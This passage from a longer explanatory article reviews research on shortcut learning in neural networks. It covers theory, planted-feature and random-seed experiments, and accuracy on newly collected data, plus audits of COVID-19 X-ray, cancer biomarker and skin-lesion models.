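Training reduces a model's error on the collected data. In the 95/80/50 example, the shortcut feature predicts the label better than the core feature does in that data, so a model that uses the shortcut has been trained successfully. But networks can also rely on a shortcut that predicts the label less well than the core feature. To explain this, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input.

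In one study, researchers created data in which the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut feature was at best equally reliable. They mixed both features into lists of 100 numbers and varied how strongly the shortcut feature showed up. When it was strong enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature, even though it was less reliable. This bias was larger in networks with more layers. The researchers also made pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was four times as large as the square, even if that colour was the less reliable clue.

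The study's mathematical analysis covers very wide two-layer networks. In a linear network, a feature's strength in the input creates no bias. A network that uses ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative values with zero, relies more on the feature with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's strength in the input and $\mu$ rises with its reliability. A feature that is right 85% of the time has $\mu = 1.04$, and one that is right 90% of the time has $\mu = 1.28$, so the network relies more on the less reliable feature once that feature is about 24% stronger. The derivation uses several approximations, so the threshold in a real network may be quite different.

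Hermann and colleagues also tested photographs of land birds and water birds, where the background usually matched the type of bird. As they made the background a more reliable clue, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would have for an ideal classifier. Accuracy on those birds improved when they enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background or removed the background's colour. The pneumonia detector may have had a similar problem, since most parts of each X-ray revealed which hospital it came from, while signs of pneumonia can be confined to a small area.

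Networks also rely more readily on simple features than on complex ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough for a perfect score. Replacing the photograph did not change the networks' answers, which depended entirely on the digit. Larger networks, combinations of networks and several standard remedies gave the same result. The 2026 paper adds that analysing the most important components of trained networks does reveal attention to the photograph, so networks may learn features that have no visible effect on their answers. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained to classify textures relied on a few simple,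 coarse patterns, although a larger number of fine ones predicted the label better.

Researchers have not settled whether simplicity itself is the cause. *Position* (2026) summarises work in which networks first learned the average differences between classes and only later more complicated statistical patterns. It also suggests that networks may instead learn whatever patterns occur most often, and that simple patterns happen to be common in nature or in the data people collect.

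Frequency does seem to matter. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed data in which most examples share the shortcut and so form large clusters. They prove that a linear network learns the features of large clusters faster. After training, if the clusters point in unrelated directions, the weight on a cluster's feature is

$$w = \frac{\pi m}{v + \pi m^2}$$

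where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the examples, $m$ is its distance from the origin and $v$ is the average variance within clusters. With $m = 1$ and $v = 0.5$, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.47, and one with 5% gets 0.09. With no variance both would get a weight of 1, so the imbalance comes from the combination of unequal clusters and scattered data. Experiments with ResNet-18 pointed the same way, since shortcut features were poorer predictors but more available. A feature can also stand out because it varies a lot. In the coloured digits that *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* examined, colour accounted for more of the variation in the raw images than the digits did, and networks picked it up early in training.

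LaBonte and Muthukumar show how the feature a network learns first can keep it from learning a better one. In their data, the core feature is whether two inputs differ. This predicts the label perfectly, but neither input predicts it alone. A third input matches the label in most examples. The best rule would ignore the third input, but a two-layer network learns it first. Once the network gets most examples right with high confidence, those examples produce almost no further correction. The examples where the third input doesn't match the label still do, but there are too few of them for the network to learn the core feature.

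LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy then approaches 100% where the shortcut matches the label and 0% where it conflicts. This happens even with about enough data to learn the core feature if there were no shortcut. The proof assumes that exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with more exceptions, the network eventually learned the core feature and classified both groups correctly, although it also kept the shortcut. If exceptions made up 5% of the data, a network that had learned only the shortcut would score 95% on an internal test, and its developer could not know that 100% was possible.

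More training data can help or hurt, depending on which feature predicts better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The cost of a rule $p$ on $N$ examples, in bits, is

$$L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule itself and the rest is the cost of recording the labels with the rule's help. A better predictor makes each label cheaper to record. With few examples the length of the rule matters most, so a simple shortcut can win. As $N$ grows, the better predictor wins however complicated it is.

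In the 95/80/50 example, encoding each label takes 0.29 bits with the shortcut feature and 0.72 bits with the core feature. If the shortcut rule took 1,000 more bits to describe than the core rule, the core rule would give the shorter total description up to about 2,300 examples, and the shortcut rule would give the shorter one beyond that. If the shortcut rule were also simpler, it would give the shorter total at every sample size. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore prevents reliance on a shortcut only when the core feature is the better predictor in that data.

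Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with colours and watermarks as additional clues. The amounts of data at which networks switched between features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted amounts. The theory compares rules that each use a separate set of features, but real networks often blend them. The researchers also planted the clues, as in most of the experiments above, so this work explains why networks take shortcuts but does not show how often real data contain them.

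### When a non-causal feature does no harm

The argument applies only to features whose relation to the label weakens in use. If the shortcut feature in the worked example were also right 95% of the time in use, the shortcut rule would be 95% accurate there, and replacing it with the core rule would lower accuracy by 15 points. This holds whether or not the feature causes the label. If the shortcut feature were right 85% of the time in use, the test score would be ten points too high, but the shortcut rule would still beat the core rule. The shortcut rule becomes the worse choice only when the feature is right less than 80% of the time in use.

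Many features are partly stable, so discarding every suspect feature can lose useful information. Tanaka and colleagues point out that their decomposition holds exactly only if the spurious feature adds nothing in use, and that the 23 features affected by stretching also carried information that survived it. When they calculated all 59 features from the order of the solutions instead of their values, R² was 0.66 on both the original and the stretched problems. It was only 0.45 for the model that left out the 23 features.

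Whether a feature stays stable can also depend on how people work where the model is used. Ink marks would remain a good clue to skin cancer in a clinic where doctors marked suspicious lesions before running the model, but not in one that ran the model first. Where doctors marked lesions first, the model could be accurate but of little use, because it would mostly repeat what they had already concluded.

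## Experiments on when test accuracy carries over

The pneumonia study and the arithmetic of shortcuts both show that a test score can be far higher than a model's accuracy on new data. Researchers have run three main kinds of experiment to find out how much accuracy usually survives a change of data. In some, they plant a misleading feature in the data so that they know what to look for when they test a model. In others, they train the same model many times with different random numbers and check whether the versions with equal test scores also perform equally well on changed data. In the largest experiments, they compare the scores of hundreds of trained models on the original test with their scores on newly collected data.

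### Planted features and the worst group

In Waterbirds, a popular data set that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, a model must tell water birds from land birds. By design, most of the birds appear against a matching background of water or land, so a model can use the background as a shortcut, which fails on the exceptions.

Average accuracy can hide that failure, so researchers sort the pictures into four groups by bird and background, calculate the accuracy in each, and report the lowest as the worst-group accuracy. A model that used only the background would have a worst-group accuracy of 0%, however high its average. Compton and colleagues also reported worst-group accuracy, for patients at two hospitals.

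The measure requires a record of every picture's background, and the worst group is usually small. If the test set has only 25 water birds on land and a model gets 20 of them right, its accuracy in that group is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 96%.

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) planted features in collections of sound recordings by choosing which clips to include. To make laughter a shortcut for applause, they used only applause clips that also contained laughter, and only clips without laughter for the other four sounds. They trained one model on this collection and another on a clean collection with no laughter, and did the same for four other pairs of sounds. The score in the table is the average of the share of target clips that the model recognised and the share of other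 clips that it correctly left out, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Target sound | Planted sound | Shortcut collection: internal test | Same model, planted sound absent | Clean collection: internal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.899 |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.762 |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 |
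| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.856 |

Four of the five models did significantly worse once the planted sound was gone, so they had learned the shortcut. A developer comparing internal scores would have chosen all four over the models from the clean collection. For liquids, the chosen model scored two points higher than the clean one on its internal test but 25 points lower on clips without speech. The other differences between the last two columns are three to six points, which is within the margin of error for a test with 50 clips of each sound.

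The dog model did not use the clock, although every dog clip had a clock and none of the others did. A misleading pattern in the data therefore does not prove that a model relies on it. Testing for reliance requires removing the feature and measuring the effect. Experiments with planted features can do this precisely, but they cannot show how often such features occur in the data developers use.

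### Finding a feature that nobody has named

Removing a feature requires knowing what it is. Bolaños and colleagues also tested whether an automatic procedure could identify the planted sounds without prior information about them. The procedure blanks out short segments of a clip and keeps the 10% that most affect the model's answer. Six audio-language models then describe what can be heard in those segments, and another language model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into a few recurring concepts. The procedure reports a concept if at least three of the six audio models support it.

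It clearly identified three of the four shortcuts the models had learned, reporting "Laughter", "Male Speech" and "Speaking". For the bird model it reported only "Continuous Sound", which a person would have to play back to recognise as wind. It did not falsely report a planted sound for any of the clean models, or the clock for the dog model, but it did produce some unexpected labels. For the clean applause model it listed "Explosion", apparently a misdescription of applause, and "Beep", which the researchers traced to music that had been cut off abruptly. They could recognise these as oddities because they had built the data themselves, but someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to investigate each one.

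Four shortcuts are also a small sample, and all four were sounds that people can name. The result was weakest for wind, which tends to last through a clip. A faint hum from one recording device might be even harder to detect by blanking short segments.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated a similar search for text. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that detects the pattern in a text. The procedure keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and the procedure measures whether the classifier's answer changes.

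Ravuru and Srivastava applied this method to two widely used language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The search found two shortcuts that earlier researchers had identified by hand, negation and a large overlap in words. In the training data, for example, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appeared. Rewriting confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten candidate features, but RoBERTa on only six. Both models had learned from the same data, so inspecting the data alone would not have revealed this difference. When they used the confirmed features to correct the models, accuracy on a stress test for word overlap rose by up to 12.6 percentage points.

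These searches reduce the need to guess the feature in advance, but they still work only if a language model can express the feature in words or code. In the pneumonia study, a network could identify the hospital from most parts of an X-ray, and no short description would have covered everything it used.

### Correcting a shortcut

Once developers know about a shortcut, they can try to train the model not to use it. Some methods give more weight to the groups where the model does worst, and others retrain the last layer of the network on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods on images under conditions meant to resemble medical work. There was little data, the misleading feature was very strongly linked to the label, and the validation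 set had the same link.

Methods that used explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than those that did not. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation. It alters training images just enough to change the model's answer, then adds the altered versions to the training data to break the misleading link. Bender was also the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced this method, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence. Delzer and Bender report that earlier independent comparisons had mixed results and sometimes found ordinary training as good as the best special methods.

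Their practical findings are less encouraging. All but one of the methods they tested need to know which group each example belongs to. People rarely have time to record this, and an automatic tool that clusters heatmaps struggled when the features were complex or the groups very unequal. The validation sets also had too few exceptions to compare versions of a model reliably. If a validation set contains five water birds on land, one picture changes that group's accuracy by 20 percentage points, so the choice of the "best" version depends largely on luck.

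It is also hard to tell which correction method is best, because the methods rank differently on different test data sets. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, looked at published results for 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, and results on the two were negatively correlated across all the methods.

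Bell and colleagues then proposed three requirements for a valid benchmark. An ordinarily trained model must do clearly worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is nothing to correct. Different correction methods must get different scores. And a benchmark must agree most with other benchmarks where the shortcut causes a similar amount of difficulty. They measure that difficulty as

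$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{ordinary model})}$$

The reweighted model is the same network, trained with more weight on examples from small groups, which discourages the shortcut. $K$ is high if this makes the correct answers in the worst group much more probable, and around zero or below if the group is hard for some other reason. $K$ was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, which suggests that NICO++ is difficult mainly for reasons other than a shortcut.

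ImageNetBG, a benchmark meant to test reliance on image backgrounds, failed all three requirements. An ordinary model's accuracy hardly differed between the benchmark's groups (a standard deviation of 0.65 percentage points, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds), so doing well on it did not show that a method could correct anything. MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, met the first two requirements but failed the third. Waterbirds tied for first on the third requirement with Citybirds, a near copy that Bell and colleagues had made with urban and rural backgrounds, and including this copy in the comparison may have helped Waterbirds.

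They advise choosing a method that works on the benchmark whose $K$ is closest to that of one's own data. This is sensible, but calculating $K$ again requires group labels. A developer who says that a standard method has removed a shortcut should therefore have tested the corrected model on examples where that shortcut fails.

### The same training with different random numbers

Experiments with planted features show what can go wrong when the data favour a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues instead tested for underspecification by training the same model repeatedly on the same data, changing little except the random seed (a number that sets arbitrary details such as the network's starting values). They then checked whether models with equal internal scores had different stress-test results.

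Their vision experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network. The BiT copies all started from one version already trained on a much larger collection, and differed only in the final stage of training. The stress tests used distorted ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings. The table shows each network's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

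| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undistorted | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

All the ResNet-50 copies did badly on pixelated photographs, but the standard deviation of their scores was also 24 times as large as on the ordinary test. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would typically be about half a percentage point apart on ordinary photographs and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict how it would do on the distorted photographs.

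Copies of a model with similar average accuracy can also disagree about individual cases. The spread in accuracy on ObjectNet was small, but two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 51% of its photographs, compared with 16% on ImageNet. Two BiT copies differed on 25% and 6%. More data and a larger network thus reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in models designed for medical use. One model detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, from photographs of the eye. Ten copies trained with different random seeds had similar AUCs on the standard test of 3,712 images. Their AUCs varied significantly more on 287 images from a type of camera that had not supplied any training data (p = 0.007). The researchers also compared two of the copies on calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 30% of the patients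 given a 30% risk have the disease. Their calibration was nearly identical for the four familiar cameras and clearly different for the new one. A clinic with the new camera could therefore have received reliable or unreliable risk estimates depending on the random seed used in training.

Another model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Researchers trained 15 versions of it, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. On unaltered test records, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on a measure similar to AUC. The researchers suspected that the models relied on hospital routine. Staff measure most patients' kidney function in the morning but take extra samples from patients they are worried about, so the time of a test can help predict kidney injury whatever the result.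 When the researchers shifted the times in the records by some hours and removed blood tests that were not needed for the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more between versions. These alterations also changed the decisions of two versions that differed only in their seed, mostly at different points in the patients' records.

In a preliminary test, a version trained without the time of day had the same internal score, so a developer could have removed this clue without lowering the reported performance.

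Arbitrary choices other than the seed also matter. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that any one of them can represent its group, and each score used a different selection of representatives. The scores did about equally well on British people like those in the training data. Their ranking on people from other backgrounds was only weakly correlated (0.135) with their ranking on the British test.

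A small spread between copies does not justify confidence, because all the copies may have learned the same shortcut. If the spread is large, a stress test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, so a supplier who retrains a model, even on the same data with the same code, has to test it again. D'Amour and colleagues also warn that averaging the answers of several copies does not necessarily help, since some of the copies may be bad.

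### Many models on newly collected data

Comparisons of many models suggest that test scores are a better guide to other data than the experiments so far might imply. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They took new pictures from the original sources and followed the original selection and labelling procedures as closely as they could. They tested a decade's worth of published models on these new sets.

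Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed, and straight lines fitted the results well:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{original} - 72.7\% \qquad \text{ImageNet: } \text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{original} - 20.2\%$$

Because both slopes are greater than one, the more accurate models lost less accuracy. The most accurate CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the least accurate one in the researchers' summary fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

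This pattern is evidence against overuse of the old test sets as the cause of the drop, since overuse should have made the later models lose most, and they lost least. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. They could almost exactly reproduce the original ImageNet scores by keeping only the easiest candidates for the new test. A drop in accuracy on new data therefore does not by itself prove that a model relies on a shortcut, because even a careful attempt to repeat a data set can lower a model's accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

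*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models and to larger changes in the data. These included satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region, and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. The paper plotted each model's accuracy on the new data against its internal accuracy, after stretching both scales near 0% and 100%. The table gives the R² for several changes, where 1 means that every model lies exactly on a line.

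| Training data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New pictures from the same source | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New pictures from the same source | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues varied models' size, training time and amount of training data. These changes moved the models along the line relating accuracy on the original test to accuracy on data from a different source, but rarely away from it. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture according to the stored pictures it most resembles, lay on the same line as modern networks.

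To explain the lines, they analysed a simple case with two equally common classes, whose examples scatter around two central points. Collecting data elsewhere multiplies the distance between the centres by $\alpha$ and the scatter by $\gamma$, and also moves the centres in a random direction. With many features, the accuracies of a linear model then satisfy

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{internal accuracy})$$

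where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the stretching of the scale. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, models with internal accuracies of 80%, 95% and 99% score about 72%, 88% and 95% on the new data. The order stays the same for any positive ratio, but the size of the loss depends on the ratio, which nobody can calculate from the internal test.

The derivation assumes that the data shift in a random direction, independent of the models being compared. When there are many features, such a shift hardly affects any one model. Miller and colleagues point out that the line can disappear when someone who knows the models chooses the direction. A broken shortcut is a milder version of the same problem, because the data change in the feature that some models rely on.

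Miller and colleagues found a clear exception when models had to detect tumours in images of breast tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training data and used its own staining and scanning methods. Among models with an internal accuracy of 95%, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The variation remained after averaging each type of model over ten training runs, and adding artificially altered images to the training data only reduced it. For a hospital choosing a model, this result is more relevant than the near-perfect lines for everyday photographs.

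### When better internal scores go with worse results

In that exception, the hospital could learn little from the internal score. Higher internal accuracy can also go with lower accuracy elsewhere, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* with more than 400 networks trained on satellite images. They chose the training images so that the region of the world was linked to the label, and corrupted labels with a probability of one half. Among the networks that had trained until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones, those with higher internal accuracy had lower accuracy on ordinary satellite images.

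In these experiments, a shortcut alone did not reverse the order of the networks. The labels also had to be noisy, and the networks had to memorise them. When the labels were correct, networks that did better on one test also did better on the other, even though region and label were still linked. When the labels were noisy but training stopped before the networks had memorised them, the relation was weaker but still positive.

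The researchers explain the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. To memorise wrong labels, the model has to put some weight on irrelevant features that happen to distinguish those examples. Each of these weights may be small, but a change in the data can shift many of the features at once. Suppose 100 irrelevant features each have a weight of 0.1, and the change moves each by an average of 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score. Together they lower it by 5, so a case that was correctly scored above zero, at 1, falls to about −4 and the model gets it wrong. With only 30 such features, the score falls by 1.5 to about −0.5, and random variation will keep some cases above zero.

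More training data made this worse in their simulations. At a fixed error rate, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise, and internal accuracy rose while accuracy on the changed data fell. However, corrupting labels with a probability of one half is extreme. When the pneumonia study's labelling software was checked, 14 of 122 labels (about 11%) were wrong. Sanyal and colleagues also ran an experiment with coloured digits, which showed a reversal only at the higher noise levels they tried.

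The ranking of the five models in the pneumonia study was exactly reversed at Indiana, even though no labels had been deliberately corrupted. Miller and colleagues compared models trained on the same data and scored on the same internal test. In the pneumonia study, each model had its own training data and internal test, with a different link between hospital and disease, so a higher internal score mainly reflected an easier test. Scores stated by different suppliers, each measured on the supplier's own data, are more like those in the pneumonia study, so the evidence for stable rankings does not cover them.

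An average over the new data can also hide a reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) found shifted test sets on which models with better internal scores tended to do better overall but worse on some groups of examples. Suppose a shortcut still works for 80% of the new cases. Model A gets 80% of those cases right and 60% of the rest, for an average of 76%. Model B, which has a higher internal score and relies more on the shortcut, gets 90% and 40% right, for an average of 80%. B is more accurate on average, as expected from its internal score, but 20 points less accurate on the cases where the shortcut fails. Whether B is the better choice depends on who the people in those cases are and how errors would affect them.

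### Ranking models and predicting their accuracy

The original finding holds as a claim about ranking. Among models trained on the same data and evaluated on the same internal test, a model with much higher accuracy on that test will usually have higher average accuracy on new data, provided the new data differ in broad ways unrelated to a particular shortcut.

The words "much better" reconcile the near-perfect lines with the results for random seeds. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested had original scores from 21% to 83%, and across such a wide range, small departures from the line barely affect R². The copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained differed by only fractions of a point in internal accuracy, which gave little basis for ranking them. Even among Recht and colleagues' models, the one ranked first on the original ImageNet test (82.9%) came third on the new test,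 and the one ranked fourth (82.5%) came first. A buyer can learn something from comparing scores of 70% and 95% on the same test, but very little from comparing 94% and 95%.

A model's internal score is not enough to predict its accuracy on new data. Even when models' scores on the original and new data lie close to a line, researchers can draw that line only after testing other models on labelled examples of the new data. The line also differs between data sets. By the two formulas of Recht and colleagues, an original score of 85% corresponds to about 71% on the new CIFAR-10 pictures and 74% on the new ImageNet ones, while an original score of 95% corresponds to about 88% and 85%. For the tumour images, there was no line to predict from.

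*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes a way to predict accuracy on new data without labels for that data. It measures how often pairs of models give the same answer, which requires only the inputs. Where accuracy on the new data is linearly related to test accuracy, agreement between neural networks tends to follow a similar line, which can be used to estimate the unknown line for accuracy. The method needs several models for the same task and is useful only where such a linear relationship exists. Models that have learned the same shortcut can also agree on wrong answers.

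## What audits and surveys find, and how often

Audits give some evidence of how often models built for real tasks rely on shortcuts, which experiments with planted features do not show. In an audit, researchers examine a model or data set built for a real purpose and look for features that will not generalise. In a survey, they read many published studies in less detail and count those with a particular fault. Most audits so far concern medicine.

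### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source of the X-ray

In 2020 many research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of them had taken all their positive images from one collection and all the negative ones from another. Any visible difference between the two collections then predicts the disease perfectly. In the pneumonia study, the hospital was a much weaker clue, since both hospitals had patients with and without pneumonia.

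DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt this kind of data set to see what networks learn from it. They combined 408 positive X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with negative X-rays from the NIH collection. Networks trained on these images did very well on an internal test but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Valencia images, expecting fewer misleading clues because the positive and negative images came from the same region. These networks also did well internally and badly elsewhere. The negative Valencia images all came from one hospital, while the positive ones came from several hospitals and a different period.

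The researchers checked two other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks lost as much performance, so network size did not explain it. The drop also remained when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 in it, which made the labels in the two data sets more alike.

Heatmaps suggested that the networks were using the edges of the images and the markers that show left and right. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by editing the images. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners raised the odds about 700-fold. Swapping or moving random patches of the same size had much less effect. These results come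 from individual images, but they are better evidence of reliance than a heatmap because the edits changed the network's output.

Testing at another hospital did not expose every shortcut. Shoulder position differed between positive and negative images in both data sets, so a network could use it in either. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well in the new images as in the old ones. Some of their performance on the external test may therefore have had nothing to do with the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from detecting the disease, although they inferred this share rather than measuring it.

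In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (2021), a second group, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, reported an even larger drop. They trained a network to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia on X-rays cropped to the lungs. When the COVID-19 images came from Germany and the pneumonia images from the NIH, the AUC was 1.00 on new images from the same sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. An AUC worse than guessing can happen when features that identify the source are associated with the opposite class in the new images. When both classes came from Valencia, the AUC was 0.96 on new images from the same sources and 0.63 on images from others.

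Ben Ahmed and colleagues also list a dozen earlier studies whose comparison images came from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average. A network could have scored well in those studies by distinguishing children from adults.

### The same designs on hospital data

Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, checked whether the published designs would do better with better data. They retrained ten of them on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospitals, labelled using laboratory tests for the virus. They then tested each design on new images from the same national collection, from Leeds, which had supplied no training data, and from Granada in Spain. The last column of the table is calculated from the number of negative X-rays in each test, and the other figures are from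 the paper.

| Test | X-rays | Share positive | AUC, all ten designs | Accuracy of the best design | Accuracy of always answering "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same national collection | 824 | 33% | 0.63–0.75 | 70% | 67% |
| Leeds | 11,204 | 16% | 0.65–0.78 | 75% | 84% |
| Granada | 852 | 50% | 0.59–0.71 | 63% | 50% |

Each design's AUC at Leeds was within 0.03 of its AUC on the internal test. The internal test therefore predicted performance at another British hospital well, but that performance was mediocre. At Leeds, only 23% to 34% of the patients the models flagged had COVID-19. The near-perfect scores of 2020 had apparently depended on how researchers assembled their images, since the same kinds of network scored far lower on this data.

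Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because an infected patient can have a normal X-ray, as 76 of the 426 positive patients in Granada did. Granada also defined a positive case differently from the British hospitals, so faults in the models do not fully explain their lower scores there.

Other lung diseases caused some of the errors too. When Harkness and colleagues removed Leeds patients with other kinds of pneumonia, the best design's AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88. Its precision rose from 34% to 98%, but that comparison is misleading. The reported scores imply that nearly nine in ten of the remaining patients had COVID-19, and that high proportion alone would have raised the precision.

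### Cancer models compared with a pathologist's grade

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. Choosing a treatment often also requires a molecular test for a biomarker, such as a mutation in the gene BRAF. Several research groups have trained networks to predict biomarkers from the microscope images, which would be faster and cheaper than molecular testing. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) examined whether these networks detect the biomarker itself or something that tends to occur with it. They analysed more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer.

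BRAF mutations often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a fault in DNA repair. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI and that half of those have the mutation, compared with 5% of the other 800. A model that detects only MSI would have an AUC of 0.80 for the mutation, but its AUC within either group would be only 0.5.

Dawood and colleagues looked for this pattern by scoring models within subgroups, such as only tumours with MSI or only high-grade breast cancers. Accuracy fell substantially, according to a University of Warwick press release that Technology Networks republished as *AI Cancer Tools Risk “Shortcut Learning”*. For some tasks the models scored just over 80%, while predictions from tumour grade alone scored about 75%. Pathologists already record grade, which describes how abnormal the tumour looks, so in those cases the network added about five percentage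 points of accuracy.

This fault differs from the one in the COVID-19 detectors because MSI and BRAF mutations are linked in the tumours themselves. The link may well hold at other hospitals, so a model that relied on it could pass an external test. It would still fail for patients whose biomarkers do not follow the usual pattern, and a separate BRAF test is most informative for those patients. Dawood and colleagues conclude that the models cannot yet replace molecular tests but could, with caution, help decide which patients to test first.

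### Looking for shortcuts before training

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method that audits the data rather than a finished model, so a developer can use it before paying for the model. For every recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph, it measures utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how well a network can predict the attribute from the input. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut.

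If doctors mostly measure moles that worry them, a ruler in a photograph of a mole helps predict cancer and is easy to detect. The type of camera can also help predict cancer if a cancer clinic and a general practice use different ones, although a person looking at the photographs might never notice the difference.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, some cancerous and some harmless.

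| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions ranked highest on both measures. Neither has medical meaning, but they can indicate which camera or clinic a photograph came from. The researchers had resized and cropped all the photographs to the same dimensions before the audit, so the original size must have left other traces in the image.

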